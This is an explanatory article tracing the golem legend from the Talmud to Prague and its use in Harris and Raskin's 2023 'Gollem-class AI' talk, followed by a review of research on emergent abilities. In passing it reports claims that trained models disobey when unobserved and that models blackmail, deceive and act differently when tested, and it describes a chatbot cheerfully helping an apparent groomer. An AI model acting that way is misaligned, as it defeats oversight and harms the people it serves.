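# The golem in public warnings about generative AI since 2023

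## What is a golem, and which parts of the legend do writers on AI use?

In Jewish legend, a golem is a humanlike creature that someone shapes from earth and brings to life with holy names or letters. It serves its maker and usually cannot speak. In some tales it grows so strong that its maker has to turn it back into dust. The legend has roots in the Bible and the Talmud. The best-known version, in which a rabbi in sixteenth-century Prague makes a golem to protect the city's Jews, arose long after that century.

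Since 2023, campaigners, rabbis, scholars and newspaper columnists have used the golem to describe large language models. These computer programs learn from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and their developers then train them further to answer requests and carry out tasks. ChatGPT, released on 30 November 2022, brought such a model to the general public. The most widely viewed comparison is "Gollem-class AI", a name the technology critics Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin coined in a talk in March 2023. Computers were compared to golems long before that. *The Golem in the age of artificial intelligence* (Vudka, 2020) recounts that the mathematician Norbert Wiener likened learning machines to the golem of Prague, and that in 1965 Gershom Scholem, the historian of Jewish mysticism, proposed the name Golem Aleph for one of Israel's first computers.

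The legend changed a great deal over the centuries, and a writer who calls an AI system a golem may have any of its versions in mind.

### The word

"Golem" occurs once in the Hebrew Bible, in Psalm 139:16, where the speaker says that God's eyes saw *golmi*, "my golem". The word is hard to translate. *Three Golems I Have Known* (Dauber, 2023) quotes the King James Version, which has "my substance, yet being unperfect", and the Jewish Publication Society's 1985 translation, which has "my unformed limbs". Schäfer, in *The Golem in Berlin*, his introduction to a museum catalogue, takes it to mean an embryo. In all these readings, the word refers to a human being whom God has not finished making, rather than to something made by people.

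The rabbis of the Talmud kept this sense of something unformed. One Talmudic legend calls Adam a golem during his first twelve hours, when he had a body but no soul, according to the Jewish Virtual Library's *Golem*, an encyclopedia entry by Scholem and his fellow historian Moshe Idel. Medieval philosophers used the word for matter without form.

The word also has a less flattering meaning. The Mishnah, the early code of rabbinic law, contrasts the golem with the wise man, and in Yiddish a *goylem* is a fool or a clumsy person. Dauber points out that this meaning fits the modern comparison badly. Calling a chatbot a *goylem* in Yiddish means calling it stupid, nearly the opposite of what most people who warn about AI want to say.

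### The man who did not answer

The first artificial man in Jewish literature appears in the Babylonian Talmud, a collection of rabbinic law and story that took shape by about the sixth century. The passage (Sanhedrin 65b) is twenty-three words of Aramaic and does not use the word "golem", according to *The Golem and the Limits of Artifice* in The New Atlantis.

Posen Library's *The Righteous Create Beings* (2025) gives the story in full. A sage named Rava teaches that the righteous could create a world if they wished, and that only their sins prevent it. Rava then creates a man and sends him to a colleague, Rabbi Zera, who speaks to the man and gets no reply. Zera concludes that one of the sages made the creature and orders it to return to its dust. Two other sages, Hanina and Oshaya, study a "Book of Creation" every Sabbath eve and through it obtain a calf, which they eat.

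The passage doesn't explain why Rava conducts his experiment or why Zera ends it, so later readers have had to supply both reasons. Schäfer thinks the calf is a joke at the sages' expense, because they were trying to make a human being and only managed to make a calf, which they ate. This seems to read a lot into the wording, which doesn't hint that the two men wanted anything other than a calf.

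The passage does establish a test, in which Zera finds out what the creature is by talking to it. Dauber calls this a Talmudic version of the Turing test, the mathematician Alan Turing's proposal to judge a machine by whether its conversation can pass for a person's. A chatbot would have answered Zera, and some Jewish writers reject the whole comparison with AI for that reason. The Jewish Link (2025) made the same point as a joke, saying that Rava's man kept silent because Rava had not put a large language model inside him.

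### Recipes made of letters

*Sefer Yetzirah* ("Book of Creation"), a short and obscure work, describes how God made the universe out of ten numbers and the twenty-two letters of the Hebrew alphabet. Scholars disagree about whether it is the same book that Hanina and Oshaya studied. Medieval readers of *Sefer Yetzirah* concluded that if God created by combining letters, a person who knew the right combinations might be able to create too.

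In the twelfth and thirteenth centuries a circle of Jewish pietists in the Rhineland, the Hasidei Ashkenaz, worked out how to make an artificial man and were the first to use "golem" as the fixed name for one. Dauber quotes a recipe from a thirteenth-century commentary that bears the name of Saadia, a much earlier scholar. The maker kneads a figure from virgin earth, buries it in the ground and draws a circle around it. He then walks around the circle 442 times, reciting one of 221 alphabets on each round. The creature rises alive if he walks forward, but it sinks into the ground and dies if he walks backward and recites the same alphabets from end to beginning. Another set of instructions, which Sefaria's *The Golem* gives in English, requires white clothing, soil from a mountain where nobody has ever plowed, and at least one companion, because no one should study the book alone.

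According to Scholem's part of the encyclopedia entry, no early source mentions any practical benefit from making these golems. The rite was an ecstatic experience at the end of a course of study, and the people who performed it let the golem return to the earth once they had shown that they could raise it. In one twelfth-century retelling of the Talmud's story, the sages decide to eat the calf they have made and at once forget everything they have learned. The idea of the golem as a tool came later.

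The best-known way of stopping a golem also comes from the Middle Ages. Vudka retells a story about Ben Sira, a sage who, according to legend, was the son of the prophet Jeremiah. He and his companions create a man with the word *emet*, "truth", on his forehead. The golem begs them never to repeat the experiment, and they erase the first letter, aleph, which leaves *met*, "dead". The golem turns to ashes. In Scholem's account, its plea is a warning against idol worship, because people who see humans creating life may start to worship the makers or what they have made. Unlike this golem, the ones that made the method famous do not talk, have no view about their own existence and do not ask to be destroyed.

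### The golem of Chelm

By the fifteenth century Jews in Germany were telling stories about golems that did chores. Around 1600 people began telling such stories about a recent maker, Rabbi Elijah of Chelm in Poland, who had died in 1583. The stories about him are the first in which the golem becomes dangerous.

Gelbin (2021), in *The Golem*, finds the outline of the modern tale in a letter by Christoph Arnold, a Christian German poet, published in 1674. According to Arnold, Polish Jews make a silent man of clay to help around the house and animate him with the word *emet* on his forehead. He is small at first and grows a little every day. When he becomes stronger than the household, they remove the aleph and he collapses. Rabbi Elijah waited until his golem was too tall for him to reach the forehead, so he ordered the golem to take off a pair of boots and rubbed out the letter when he bent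 down. The clay fell on the rabbi and crushed him.

Elijah's own descendants told a gentler version, in which he sees the golem growing, fears the havoc it might cause, and tears the holy name from its forehead. The golem scratches his face as it falls. Dauber attributes this version to Rabbi Tzvi Ashkenazi, but Gelbin and *Jewish Journal*'s *Of Monsters and Minyans* (2025) attribute it to Ashkenazi's son, Jacob Emden, who is probably the right author. In the *Jewish Journal*'s translation, Elijah fears that the golem will destroy the universe.

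The golem's growth matters most for later uses of the tale. In Arnold's version, the golem keeps getting bigger, and stopping it requires reaching its forehead, which is higher with each day of delay. It kills its maker with its weight alone. It has not broken an order, and nobody accuses it of malice.

In 1712 Ashkenazi asked whether a golem like his ancestor's could count toward a minyan, the quorum of ten that Jewish communal prayer requires. One argument in favor was that the Talmud treats a person who raises an adopted child as if he had fathered the child, and one might say the same of a righteous man and the work of his hands. But he also cited the story of Rabbi Zera, who turned a man created by Rava back to dust without anyone calling him a murderer. Ashkenazi concluded that the man was not a person and that a golem therefore cannot count toward the ten. Jewish discussions of the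 legal status of AI now often cite this ruling.

### The golem of Prague

Rabbi Judah Loew of Prague, the Maharal, was a philosopher and communal leader who died in 1609. Nobody in his lifetime seems to have heard that he made a golem. Leiman (2004), in *The Adventure of the Maharal of Prague in London*, found no evidence of the story in Loew's writings, those of his disciples, the eulogies or the inscription on his gravestone. Yedidiah Weil, an eighteenth-century scholar born in Prague, listed famous golems but did not include Loew's. Leiman dated the first printed reference to 1837, and The Seforim Blog's *The Golem of Prague in Recent Rabbinic Literature* (2010) cites evidence from one year earlier. People had probably told the story aloud for some decades before that. Scholem thought that storytellers transferred it from Elijah of Chelm to Loew in the second half of the eighteenth century,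 well over a hundred years after Loew's death.

The first Prague golem was a household servant that fetched water and chopped wood "and nothing more" (Leviant, 2008, *Golem Revival*). It became a protector later, though the date is a little disputed. Jewish Renaissance (2021) dates the golem's role as a defender of the Jews to the early twentieth century, but the Yiddish writer I. L. Peretz had already used it in the 1890s. His story opens with the Prague ghetto under attack and Loew going out into the street to find clay; Posen Library's *The Golem* prints the beginning.

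Yudl Rosenberg, an Orthodox rabbi in Warsaw, made the protector famous with a book of tales published in 1909. In it, Loew creates the golem in 1580 to defend Jews against the blood libel, the false charge that they murdered Christian children to use their blood in ritual. Rosenberg presented the book as an eyewitness account by Loew's son-in-law, taken from a manuscript in the "Royal Library in Metz", which did not exist. Leiman also shows that Rosenberg took the plot of his later book about Loew, including the characters' names, from a short story by Arthur Conan Doyle. Leiman still defends Rosenberg, because a 1931 biographical sketch that Rosenberg must have contributed to lists both books as folk literature. Many readers took the golem tales for history, and Leviant says that some still do.

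Rosenberg's golem is rather well behaved. *The New Atlantis* describes him as reasonable "in a literal-minded way" and finds barely a hint in the book that he escapes control. The golem that runs wild comes more from other works, among them Jakob Grimm's 1808 retelling of the Chelm story, Paul Wegener's 1920 silent film and H. Leivick's 1921 play. The single Prague golem that people remember, who saves the ghetto and then smashes it up, combines several authors' versions.

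Jewish Magazine's *The Golem and the Passover Connection* tells a story about the golem's literal-mindedness. Loew's wife, tired from preparing for Passover, borrows the golem to carry water. She wants him to fill the barrel in the kitchen, but she tells him to pour water from the bucket into the barrel, and then she lies down to rest. The golem goes back and forth to the well, the barrel overflows into the house, and she cannot make him stop until her husband arrives. The golem followed her order exactly, but she had not told him to stop when the barrel was full because that seemed too obvious to mention.

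This episode may not be very old either. The Penn Libraries catalogue lists a chapter on carrying water for Passover in Rosenberg's 1909 book. Schäfer says Goethe's poem "The Sorcerer's Apprentice", in which an enchanted broom floods a house, descends directly from the story of the golem being misused for housework. Gelbin is more doubtful. She traces that claim to Jewish writers of the 1840s and sees the poem as an obvious model for later golem stories. The dates support her view, since Goethe wrote the poem in 1797, about forty years before the Prague golem appeared in print.

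*The Golem of Prague*, from the Jewish Museum in Prague, describes two ways Loew might have animated the golem. He either put a parchment with the name of God, the *shem*, in its mouth or wrote *emet* on its forehead. One Sabbath evening the golem turned violent. Loew erased the aleph, the golem fell, and its remains are supposed to lie in the attic of the Old-New Synagogue. Stories about Ben Sira and Elijah of Chelm included the erased letter before any story about Loew did. The erasure also makes the story different from *Frankenstein*, as *The New Atlantis* observes, because even a golem that gets out of control is eventually brought back under control.

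### The parts that writers on AI borrow

Writers who compare AI to a golem usually borrow only one or two of the parts of the legend below. Several of these parts never occur together in any early version.

| Part of the legend | Where it comes from | What writers on AI set beside it |
|---|---|---|
| Made from letters | *Sefer Yetzirah* and its medieval commentaries | Computer code, and the text from which models learn |
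| Mute | Rava's man, and most later golems (Ben Sira's speaks) | Chatbots that talk, which counts against the comparison |
| Literal | The flooded kitchen in Prague | Systems that follow the wording of a request and miss its purpose |
| Growing | The golem of Chelm | Models that gain abilities as they get larger |
| Protective | Peretz and Rosenberg on Prague | The hope that AI will serve and defend people |
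| Revocable | The reversed recitation, *emet* and *met*, the *shem* | The question of whether anyone can still switch a system off |
| Made by a named person | Rava, Elijah of Chelm, Judah Loew | The responsibility of the people and companies that build AI |

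## What did Harris and Raskin mean by "Gollem-class AI"?

Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin coined "Gollem-class AI" in *The A.I. Dilemma*, a talk they gave in San Francisco on 9 March 2023. They meant large generative models, which they thought were gaining abilities that nobody had planned. Harris immediately added that he did not mean machines with minds or goals of their own. Over the rest of the hour, both men used the word in ways that are hard to reconcile with that qualification, and they seem to have mostly stopped using it afterwards.

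### The talk

Harris is a former design ethicist at Google. Raskin is a designer who recalls in Masters of Scale's *Designing AI for people and the planet* that he invented the infinite scroll in 2006 and did not foresee what companies competing for attention would do with it. They co-founded the Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit that campaigns against harmful technology design, and both appear in *The Social Dilemma*, a 2020 Netflix documentary about social media.

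In The Great Simplification's *TGS 214 Tristan Harris Transcript* (2026), Harris says the talk began in January 2023, when people inside the AI labs called him and Raskin to warn of a big jump in capabilities. The callers thought competition between the companies had got out of control, and they wanted the two men to alert Washington and the public. Harris wasn't really following AI at the time and asked why the people already working on AI safety didn't have this handled. He and Raskin then interviewed about a hundred people and turned what they heard into a presentation.

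Harris and Raskin showed the slides to heads of institutions and media organizations in New York, Washington and San Francisco, according to Center for Humane Technology's *The AI Dilemma* (2023), the web page for the podcast version. The best-known recording is from San Francisco. Center for Humane Technology's *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the YouTube page for the video, describes the event as a private gathering of technologists and decision-makers who could influence the future of large language models. Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak introduced the speakers. Five days later, OpenAI released GPT-4, a stronger model than the one then behind ChatGPT, so some of the speakers' examples were out of date before the public heard them.

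The Singju Post has a transcript of the whole talk. The argument starts from three rules: a new technology brings new responsibilities, a technology that confers power starts a race, and a race without coordination ends in tragedy. In this account, social media was humanity's "first contact" with AI, because algorithms picked what billions of people saw. Harris said humanity lost that first contact, and that chatbots and image generators were the second. He wanted people to act before these systems became as entangled with elections, childhood and the economy as social media already was.

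Harris and Raskin asked for fairly modest measures. Harris said that the AI safety experts they had consulted mostly wanted companies to slow down the public release of large language models. He rejected stopping research or giving up on building AI. He argued that nobody puts passengers on an untested airplane, and that the makers of a model should likewise have to show that it is safe. Raskin relayed two further proposals: companies should check who gets access to a new model, and they should be liable if it leaks and someone misuses it. Harris and Raskin also wanted the heads of the labs to discuss AI on national television, as officials and scientists had discussed nuclear weapons in 1983 after the broadcast of *The Day After*, a film about nuclear war.

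Harris and Raskin expected people to object that the United States would then lose to China. Harris replied that reckless public release would itself make the country lose, because it would damage American society as social media had. Raskin added that Chinese developers often followed American work closely and benefited from models that became public.

### Why they wanted a new name

Raskin gave a technical reason. Computer vision, speech recognition and image generation used to be separate disciplines with their own textbooks. In 2017 researchers at Google introduced the transformer, a model design that can treat almost anything as a language. A developer hides some of the words in a sentence and trains the model to predict them. The same method works on images cut into patches and recordings cut into tiny units of sound, and Raskin said it also works on brain scans and DNA. An advance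 in one area could therefore carry over to all the others. He said the field was so new that it had no unified name.

These systems already had names. Raskin had spoken of "generative models" a few minutes earlier, and later in the talk he called one of the systems a "foundation model", which was already a common name for a large model that developers adapt to many uses. But these names were dull and gave a listener nothing to picture.

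The lack of a mental picture of AI seems to have bothered both of them more. Raskin recalled explaining image generators to reporters in early 2022, when only about a hundred people were using them. When he said that the program made pictures nobody had ever seen before, the reporters nodded, then asked which database the pictures came from. He compared their minds to a rubber band that stretches and snaps back. Harris thought that AI was hard to grasp because it lacked "grounding metaphors", and that the word "AI" made this worse by reminding people of Siri, Apple's voice assistant, getting simple requests wrong.

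Harris and Raskin rejected two comparisons that other people were using. One likens AI to electricity. Harris objected that electricity doesn't develop a new ability when you pump more of it through a system, whereas a language model might when its developers make it larger. (Researchers dispute how far models really do this.) The other comparison comes from critics who call language models "stochastic parrots", meaning that they string words together by probability without meaning anything. Raskin answered with a picture that an image generator had made from the words "Google soup". It shows a plastic mascot melting in hot soup, with the yellow of the mascot matching the corn. Raskin concluded that the AI knows that plastic melts, and he thought the matching yellows were a visual pun. One picture, which he chose because he particularly liked it, is weak evidence for that, and the viewer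 may be reading the pun into it.

### From the initials to the clay

Raskin formed the name from the phrase "generative large language multimodal models", which describes the new systems. They are generative because they make things, and multimodal because they handle images and sound as well as text. The initials, GLLMM, are unpronounceable, so he added two vowels and dropped an m to get "gollem", which keeps the two l's from "large language".

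Harris then explained the pun by saying that in Jewish folklore, inanimate objects suddenly gain capacities of their own, which "you didn't bake into the inanimate clay". He was describing what AI researchers call an emergent ability, which appears in larger models but not in smaller ones, and which nobody predicted from the smaller ones.

This is a loose account of the legend, since a golem's main capacity, life, is what its maker put in. The closest match to Harris's version is the growing golem of Chelm, but it only became bigger and stronger. It did not suddenly gain a new ability, such as answering questions in Persian, which is one of the examples Harris and Raskin gave for language models.

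In the next sentence, Harris said he did not mean that the models were "agentic", were doing their own things out in the world, or had their own minds and goals. He meant only that an inanimate thing suddenly had certain abilities. An agent, in this sense, is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps rather than only answering a question.

Part of this fits the legend well, since most golems only do what people tell them. But a golem also acts in the world, which distinguishes it from ordinary clay. Harris kept the legend's element of surprise but left out the golem's ability to act.

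### Thirteen gollems

In the transcript, Raskin says the word seven times and Harris says it six times. It also appears in the transcript's headings, but these match a chapter list that a viewer posted under the YouTube video, so they are not the speakers' words. The center's descriptions of the podcast and the video confirm the occasion and the main claims but do not contain the word.

| Part of the talk | Speaker | Uses | What a gollem is there |
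|---|---|---|---|
| The coinage and its explanation | Both | 3 | A kind of model, named after clay that gains capacities |
| Introduction to emergent abilities | Both | 2 | The same kind of model |
| Chemistry | Harris | 1 | A learner that teaches itself in silence |
| AI that improves AI | Raskin | 2 | Something that grows stronger and that its owner feeds |
| The race between companies, and chatbots as companions | Harris | 2 | A product that companies push on the public |
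| China, Snapchat and Facebook | Raskin | 3 | A possession that its owner cannot control or lets loose |

The first five uses are only labels, but the sixth caused trouble. Harris said that gollems had "silently taught themselves research-grade chemistry", which makes it sound as if the models had studied in secret. Raskin then explained more plainly that the knowledge was "just in the model" and that people found out about it after the release. Later that month, Senator Chris Murphy said in a much-criticized tweet that ChatGPT had taught itself advanced chemistry, which was close to Harris's version.

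Raskin also said that these systems could make themselves stronger, and asked, "How do you feed your gollem if you run out of data?" He answered with a recent experiment in which a model wrote new text, kept whatever improved its score on a test, and trained on that. He mentioned that a group of researchers had worked this out, but in the rest of his account he attributed every step to "it". The image again recalls the Chelm golem, though nobody had to feed that one. Raskin's gollem has an owner who is looking for more food, so the question, taken seriously, puts the responsibility on the owner.

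Toward the end of the talk, Harris and Raskin speak of gollems as belonging to someone. Raskin said that China's government did not trust developers to keep "their gollems" from talking about Tiananmen Square. Facebook had released its gollem thirteen days before the talk to applicants who filled out a perfunctory form, and within days somebody had leaked it to 4chan, an anonymous message board.

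The most vivid example involved Snapchat. Earlier that day, Raskin had posed as a thirteen-year-old girl and chatted with My AI, a chatbot built into the app. He told it that a man eighteen years older was taking her out of state for her birthday, and asked how to make her first time having sex special. The chatbot mentioned waiting until she was ready and practicing safe sex, then suggested candles or music. Raskin later described this as Snapchat's failure to keep its gollem from being "persuaded into grooming a child". That overstates what happened. The chatbot failed to recognize that the man in the story was grooming a girl, and it gave cheerful advice that helped him, but it did not groom anyone itself.

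The behavior of Snapchat's My AI is probably the most golem-like in the talk, though neither speaker made the connection. It went along with whatever users told it, without the judgment to stop, much like the golem in Prague who kept pouring water into a full barrel. The behavior also fits the Yiddish *goylem*, a fool.

### Does the disclaimer survive?

Harris and Raskin did try to avoid describing the models as having goals of their own. Raskin brought up the chatbot that had unnerved Kevin Roose, a New York Times reporter, by talking about his marriage, and said that it wasn't "agentically doing all this stuff". Harris said later that the new systems weren't optimizing for anything in particular. The harms he then listed, including scams, blackmail, cyberweapons and fake religions, are mostly things that people could do with a model. The harm from companies competing to make their chatbot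 a user's closest friend also comes from how people use the technology. None of these harms requires a model to have goals, so the case for slower release doesn't depend on models having them.

Other passages suggest the opposite. The viewer's chapter list on the Center for Humane Technology video puts the name about 17 minutes in and the self-taught chemistry about 34 minutes in. Just before the chemistry, Harris compared the usual way of making chatbots behave, training them on human feedback, to training a dog with a clicker. He said a nine-year-old trained this way would stop obeying "as soon as you leave the room", and he thought the same was true of the models. Most listeners would take this to mean that the models would rather be doing something else.

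A few minutes before the term was coined, Harris described a monster behind the friendly face of the new AI, one that was increasing its capabilities and might "entangle itself" with society. *GPTs and other gollems* (2023), a critical essay on a personal website, quotes the monster's motto in the first person: "INCREASE MY CAPABILITIES AND ENTANGLE MYSELF WITH SOCIETY!" The essay's main objection is that language models have no such goals, whereas a social media algorithm has the goal of keeping people scrolling and learns from every click. It describes a language model as a general-purpose tool, more like a statistical formula that turns any input into an output. The essay concludes that Harris and Raskin mistook language models for social media algorithms.

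The essay is right about the motto but a bit unfair about the name. It treats the monster and the gollem as the same creature, although Harris introduced them separately in the talk, and it omits his disclaimer, which makes much the same point as the essay. Its description of a model as a mere formula also fit the chatbots of 2023 better than the agents that companies have sold since. Still, a viewer could easily come away from the talk believing that a gollem wants things. Harris and Raskin each denied it once, and the disclaimer is accurate about what they were arguing, but elsewhere in the talk they described models as teaching themselves, strengthening themselves and misbehaving when nobody is looking.

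### What they left out of the legend

Harris gave the legend a single sentence, which didn't mention the rabbi, Prague or letters. Leaving out the letters is a little surprising, because they are the closest match between the legend and the technology. Medieval golem-makers worked from recipes made of letters, and Raskin had just explained that the new models treat images, sound and DNA as language.

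Some of the other omissions made the comparison easier. Harris and Raskin didn't mention that the traditional golem is mute. That detail would have fit poorly, because most of the dangers in the talk come from machines that talk. Raskin warned of programs that can imitate a voice from three seconds of audio, and of a system that would practice persuasion against itself until it was more persuasive than any human. The talk also leaves out the golem's role as protector of the Prague ghetto. Both speakers mentioned benefits of AI, such as medical discoveries and a Spanish tutor that Raskin had made with ChatGPT in fifteen minutes, but they never linked these to the gollem.

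They also left out the golem's literal-mindedness, which they had more or less ruled out as a topic in advance. Near the start, Raskin described the main worry of many AI researchers, an AI far smarter than people that grants wishes in the wrong way. For example, you wish to be the richest person in the world, and it kills everyone else. He called this a real concern but said it wasn't what they had come to talk about.

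The most important omission may be the erased letter, which in the legend usually lets the maker of a golem stop it. Harris and Raskin believed that no single company could stop the race, because a company that slowed down would lose to the others. The legend has no such race between rival makers. Center for Humane Technology's *Press & Media* lists a 22 March 2023 article from the entertainment site The Wrap, with a headline in which they warn that there is no "pulling the plug" on AI. So the name suited their description of the models but did little to support their main argument, which was about the companies.

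Raskin came close to the legend's idea of a responsible maker when he discussed liability, but he used the image of a parent who has to pay when a child breaks something in a supermarket.

### What became of the word

The talk's title lasted much longer than the name "Gollem-class AI". Harris and Raskin presented *The A.I. Dilemma* again on a cruise in May 2023, as Summit's *Center for Humane Technology Co-Founders Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin* (2023) records, and that summer's Aspen Ideas Festival had a session of the same name. Harris called his September talk "Beyond the AI dilemma", according to CogX's *Tristan Harris* (2023), and kept the original title for a United Nations summit that Omoro describes in *Tristan Harris at the AI for Good Global Summit*. The organizers' blurbs for these events don't mention gollems, but they are short and so give little evidence of what the speakers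 said on stage. Deciphr AI's *Joe Rogan Experience #2076*, a machine-made summary of their long podcast interview in December 2023, mentions emergent abilities and "first contact" but no golem, though such a summary could easily have missed one.

Harris's later accounts of the talk are better evidence. In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Steven Bartlett, transcribed by The Singju Post (2025), he recalled the phrase "first contact" and used "digital brain" for the models themselves. He compared artificial general intelligence, AI that can do every kind of mental work, to the ring in *The Lord of the Rings*, because whoever gets it first expects unlimited power. (The ring ruins a creature called Gollum, but Harris doesn't seem to have intended a pun.) When he told The Great Simplification the story of the phone calls and the hundred interviews, he again didn't mention the gollem,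 and he called social media algorithms a "baby AI".

Raskin has also moved on to a different image. On Masters of Scale, he asks listeners to imagine a model as an "amoral, sociopathic genius" that only wants their time, and asks whether they would let such a person near their children. He still thinks the language lacks a word, but the one he now wants is a term for a whole industry coordinating to use a technology responsibly.

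The vocabulary that survived from 2023 is about the race. NBC News used "race to recklessness" in the headline of an interview with Harris and Raskin on 22 March 2023, and Fox News Radio's *Extra* (2026) used the phrase again for an interview with Harris in September 2026. In Center for Humane Technology's *Ask Us Anything 2025* (2025), Harris and Raskin explain the companies' behavior as a cycle in which a new model brings in users, the users bring in investment, and the investment pays for the next model. Democracy Now!'s *The AI Doc* (2026) reports that Harris was still talking about the logic of an "arms race" in October 2026. It makes sense that this language lasted, because it describes what he and Raskin wanted to change and people can understand it without knowing any folklore.

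The disclaimer did not last either. By March 2026 Harris was warning of AI that "goes rogue" and of models that blackmail people, deceive them and change their behavior when they detect that they are being tested. A golem that escapes its maker's control would fit these warnings better than it fits the talk in which he used the name.

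## Do language models gain abilities that nobody gave them?

The name "Gollem" rests on the claim that language models suddenly gain abilities their makers never put in. Harris and Raskin gave four examples: arithmetic, answering questions in Persian, working out what other people think, and research-grade chemistry. Neither man named a study aloud, but each example has a likely source in the research of the time. The arithmetic and Persian results are real, though the talk described them loosely. The result about other people's thoughts was fragile, and the chemistry result probably came from a model that researchers had deliberately trained on chemistry.

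### Arithmetic

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) surveys earlier tests of emergent abilities, meaning those that larger models have and smaller ones lack. Two of its charts match the talk's arithmetic and Persian examples.

The arithmetic problems come from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests from many researchers. They cover three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication. The testers put two solved examples in front of each problem and did not train the models further. OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero at several sizes, then its scores rose sharply at 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model. Scores for Google's LaMDA followed the same pattern, rising sharply at 68 billion.

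Raskin said that the models differed only in size. This is true of GPT-3, because OpenAI trained every version on the same amount of text. But Google trained the LaMDA version that made the jump on more than twice as much text as the next smaller one, so the extra text may explain part of the improvement.

He also said that nobody could predict when the jump would come. Wei and colleagues agree, but only about particular tasks. A model's general skill at predicting text improves very predictably as developers add computing power. Specific abilities are harder to predict, and experts have guessed wrong about them. Even the largest version of GPT-3 failed a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suspected that the basic design was the problem and suggested trying another one. A much larger Google model with the same general design later passed the test.

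Harris supported the point by quoting Jeff Dean, a senior Google researcher, as saying that there were few compelling explanations for emergent abilities. The sentence comes from this survey, which Dean wrote with fifteen other people. Right after it, they suggest some partial explanations. A problem with many steps may need a model with more layers, and factual questions may need a model with enough room to store the facts. So Harris was roughly right that nobody could explain the general pattern, but researchers did have possible explanations for some abilities.

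### The scoring objection

Later in 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of the jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. Suppose a model has to write a ten-digit answer and gets credit only if every digit is right. If its chance of getting each digit right is *p*, and mistakes in different digits are independent, its chance of getting the whole answer right is *p*¹⁰.

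| Chance of getting each digit right | Chance of getting all ten right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 60% | 0.6% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 80% | 10.7% |
| 90% | 34.9% |
| 100% | 100% |

The left column rises in equal steps, while the right column barely moves at first and then rises steeply. A small test makes the rise look even more sudden. At 60% accuracy per digit, a model will more likely than not get every question wrong on a hundred-question test, and a researcher may conclude that it can't add.

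The general version of the argument starts from the regular improvement in predicting text. Schaeffer and his co-authors assume that a model with *N* parameters gets a single token (a word, part of a word or a digit) right with probability *p*(*N*) = exp(−(*N*/*c*)^α), where *c* is a positive constant and α a negative one. This probability rises smoothly toward 1 as *N* grows. If the model gets each token right or wrong independently of the others, its chance of getting *L* tokens right in a row is *p*(*N*) to the power *L*, and the rise in this chance looks more like a sudden jump as *L* increases. They admit that the independence assumption is false, but the resulting curves look a lot like the published ones.

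They then tested the idea on GPT-3, with two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they counted how many digits were wrong instead of marking each answer right or wrong, the same outputs showed smooth improvement. With more test questions, they found that even the small models did better than chance. They also found that more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities in BIG-Bench appeared under just two ways of scoring. One requires an exact match, and the other gives full credit if the model ranks the right option first and no credit otherwise. They also produced similar "emergent abilities" in image-processing networks by choosing a suitably harsh scoring method.

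This is a strong objection to the arithmetic example, though Wei and colleagues had partly anticipated it. They had found that on six tasks the models were already improving at sizes where their scores looked random. But some jumps remained when they gave partial credit, so they thought scoring didn't fully explain the jumps. Schaeffer and colleagues claim only that some reported jumps are illusions, and they couldn't test several of the models involved because the companies kept them private.

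The jumps also matter in practice. A sum with one wrong digit is wrong, and a computer program with one bad line may not run. People who use a model, or worry about somebody misusing it, often care about the all-or-nothing result that the harsh score measures. The objection mostly makes the jumps less mysterious, because somebody who had measured the small models digit by digit would have had a decent chance of predicting the improvement.

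Later research has found jumps that better scoring doesn't remove. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) rescored two large multiple-choice exams using the probability a model gave to the right answer. Performance still turned upward once the model's error in predicting text fell below a certain level. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several smooth measures, including word length and vocabulary, changed abruptly at the same time in small models.

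*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that averaging easy and hard questions together can also create an apparent threshold that neither group shows by itself. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (November 2026) concludes that scoring explains some of the reported jumps but not all. Researchers still don't know which of the remaining jumps reflect a change in how a model works internally.

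### Persian

Raskin said that developers train a model on the whole internet but teach it to answer questions only in English, and that at some size it starts answering in Persian too. "No one knows why," he added. But in the test behind the chart, the testers again gave the models two solved examples and asked a new question, without first teaching them to answer questions in English.

According to Wei and colleagues, a model needed both 62 billion parameters and the particular training text that Google had used for PaLM, a later model than LaMDA, to succeed in Persian.

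In *Searching for Needles in a Haystack*, Briakou, Cherry and Foster (2023) found about 8.1 million Persian passages in that text, and almost 80,000 matching pieces of Persian and English. The pairs were part of web pages and conversations, and Google hadn't included them in order to teach translation.

To find out how much such pairs matter, the three researchers trained smaller models without them. At one billion parameters, the models were much worse at translating major European languages into English. At eight billion, the loss was smaller. The experiment tested translation, not question answering, but it suggests that larger models depend less on ready-made examples, which partly supports Raskin's point. Nobody set out to teach PaLM to answer questions in Persian, though people did include a large amount of Persian text in its training data.

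### Theory of mind

Psychologists call the ability to work out what other people believe and want "theory of mind". Raskin said that GPT had none in 2018, reached the level of a four-year-old in 2020 and nearly that of a nine-year-old by November 2022. He and Harris found it creepy that the ability had been out for two years but researchers had noticed it only a month before the talk. Only the 2020 model had been out that long, since the November 2022 model was about four months old when they spoke.

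The source is almost certainly a study by the psychologist Michal Kosinski. He gave language models stories that psychologists use to test children. In one, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and can't see inside. A child passes the test by understanding that Sam will expect chocolate. Kosinski also used stories in which someone moves an object while its owner is away. The best model, a version of GPT-3.5, got 93% right, about as well as a nine-year-old, according to *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (2026).

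Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, made small changes to the stories and got very different results. When he made the bag transparent, so that Sam could see the popcorn, GPT-3.5 still gave a 95% probability that she believed it held chocolate. The probability was 97% when a trusted friend told Sam what was in the bag, and 87% even when she had filled the bag with popcorn and written the label herself.

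The model didn't fail every question. When Ullman asked which food Sam was delighted to have found in the transparent bag, it favored popcorn. He had first reported a failure on this question too, but that result depended on an accidental double space in his text. If an extra space can change the answer, the model probably isn't reasoning about Sam the way a child does.

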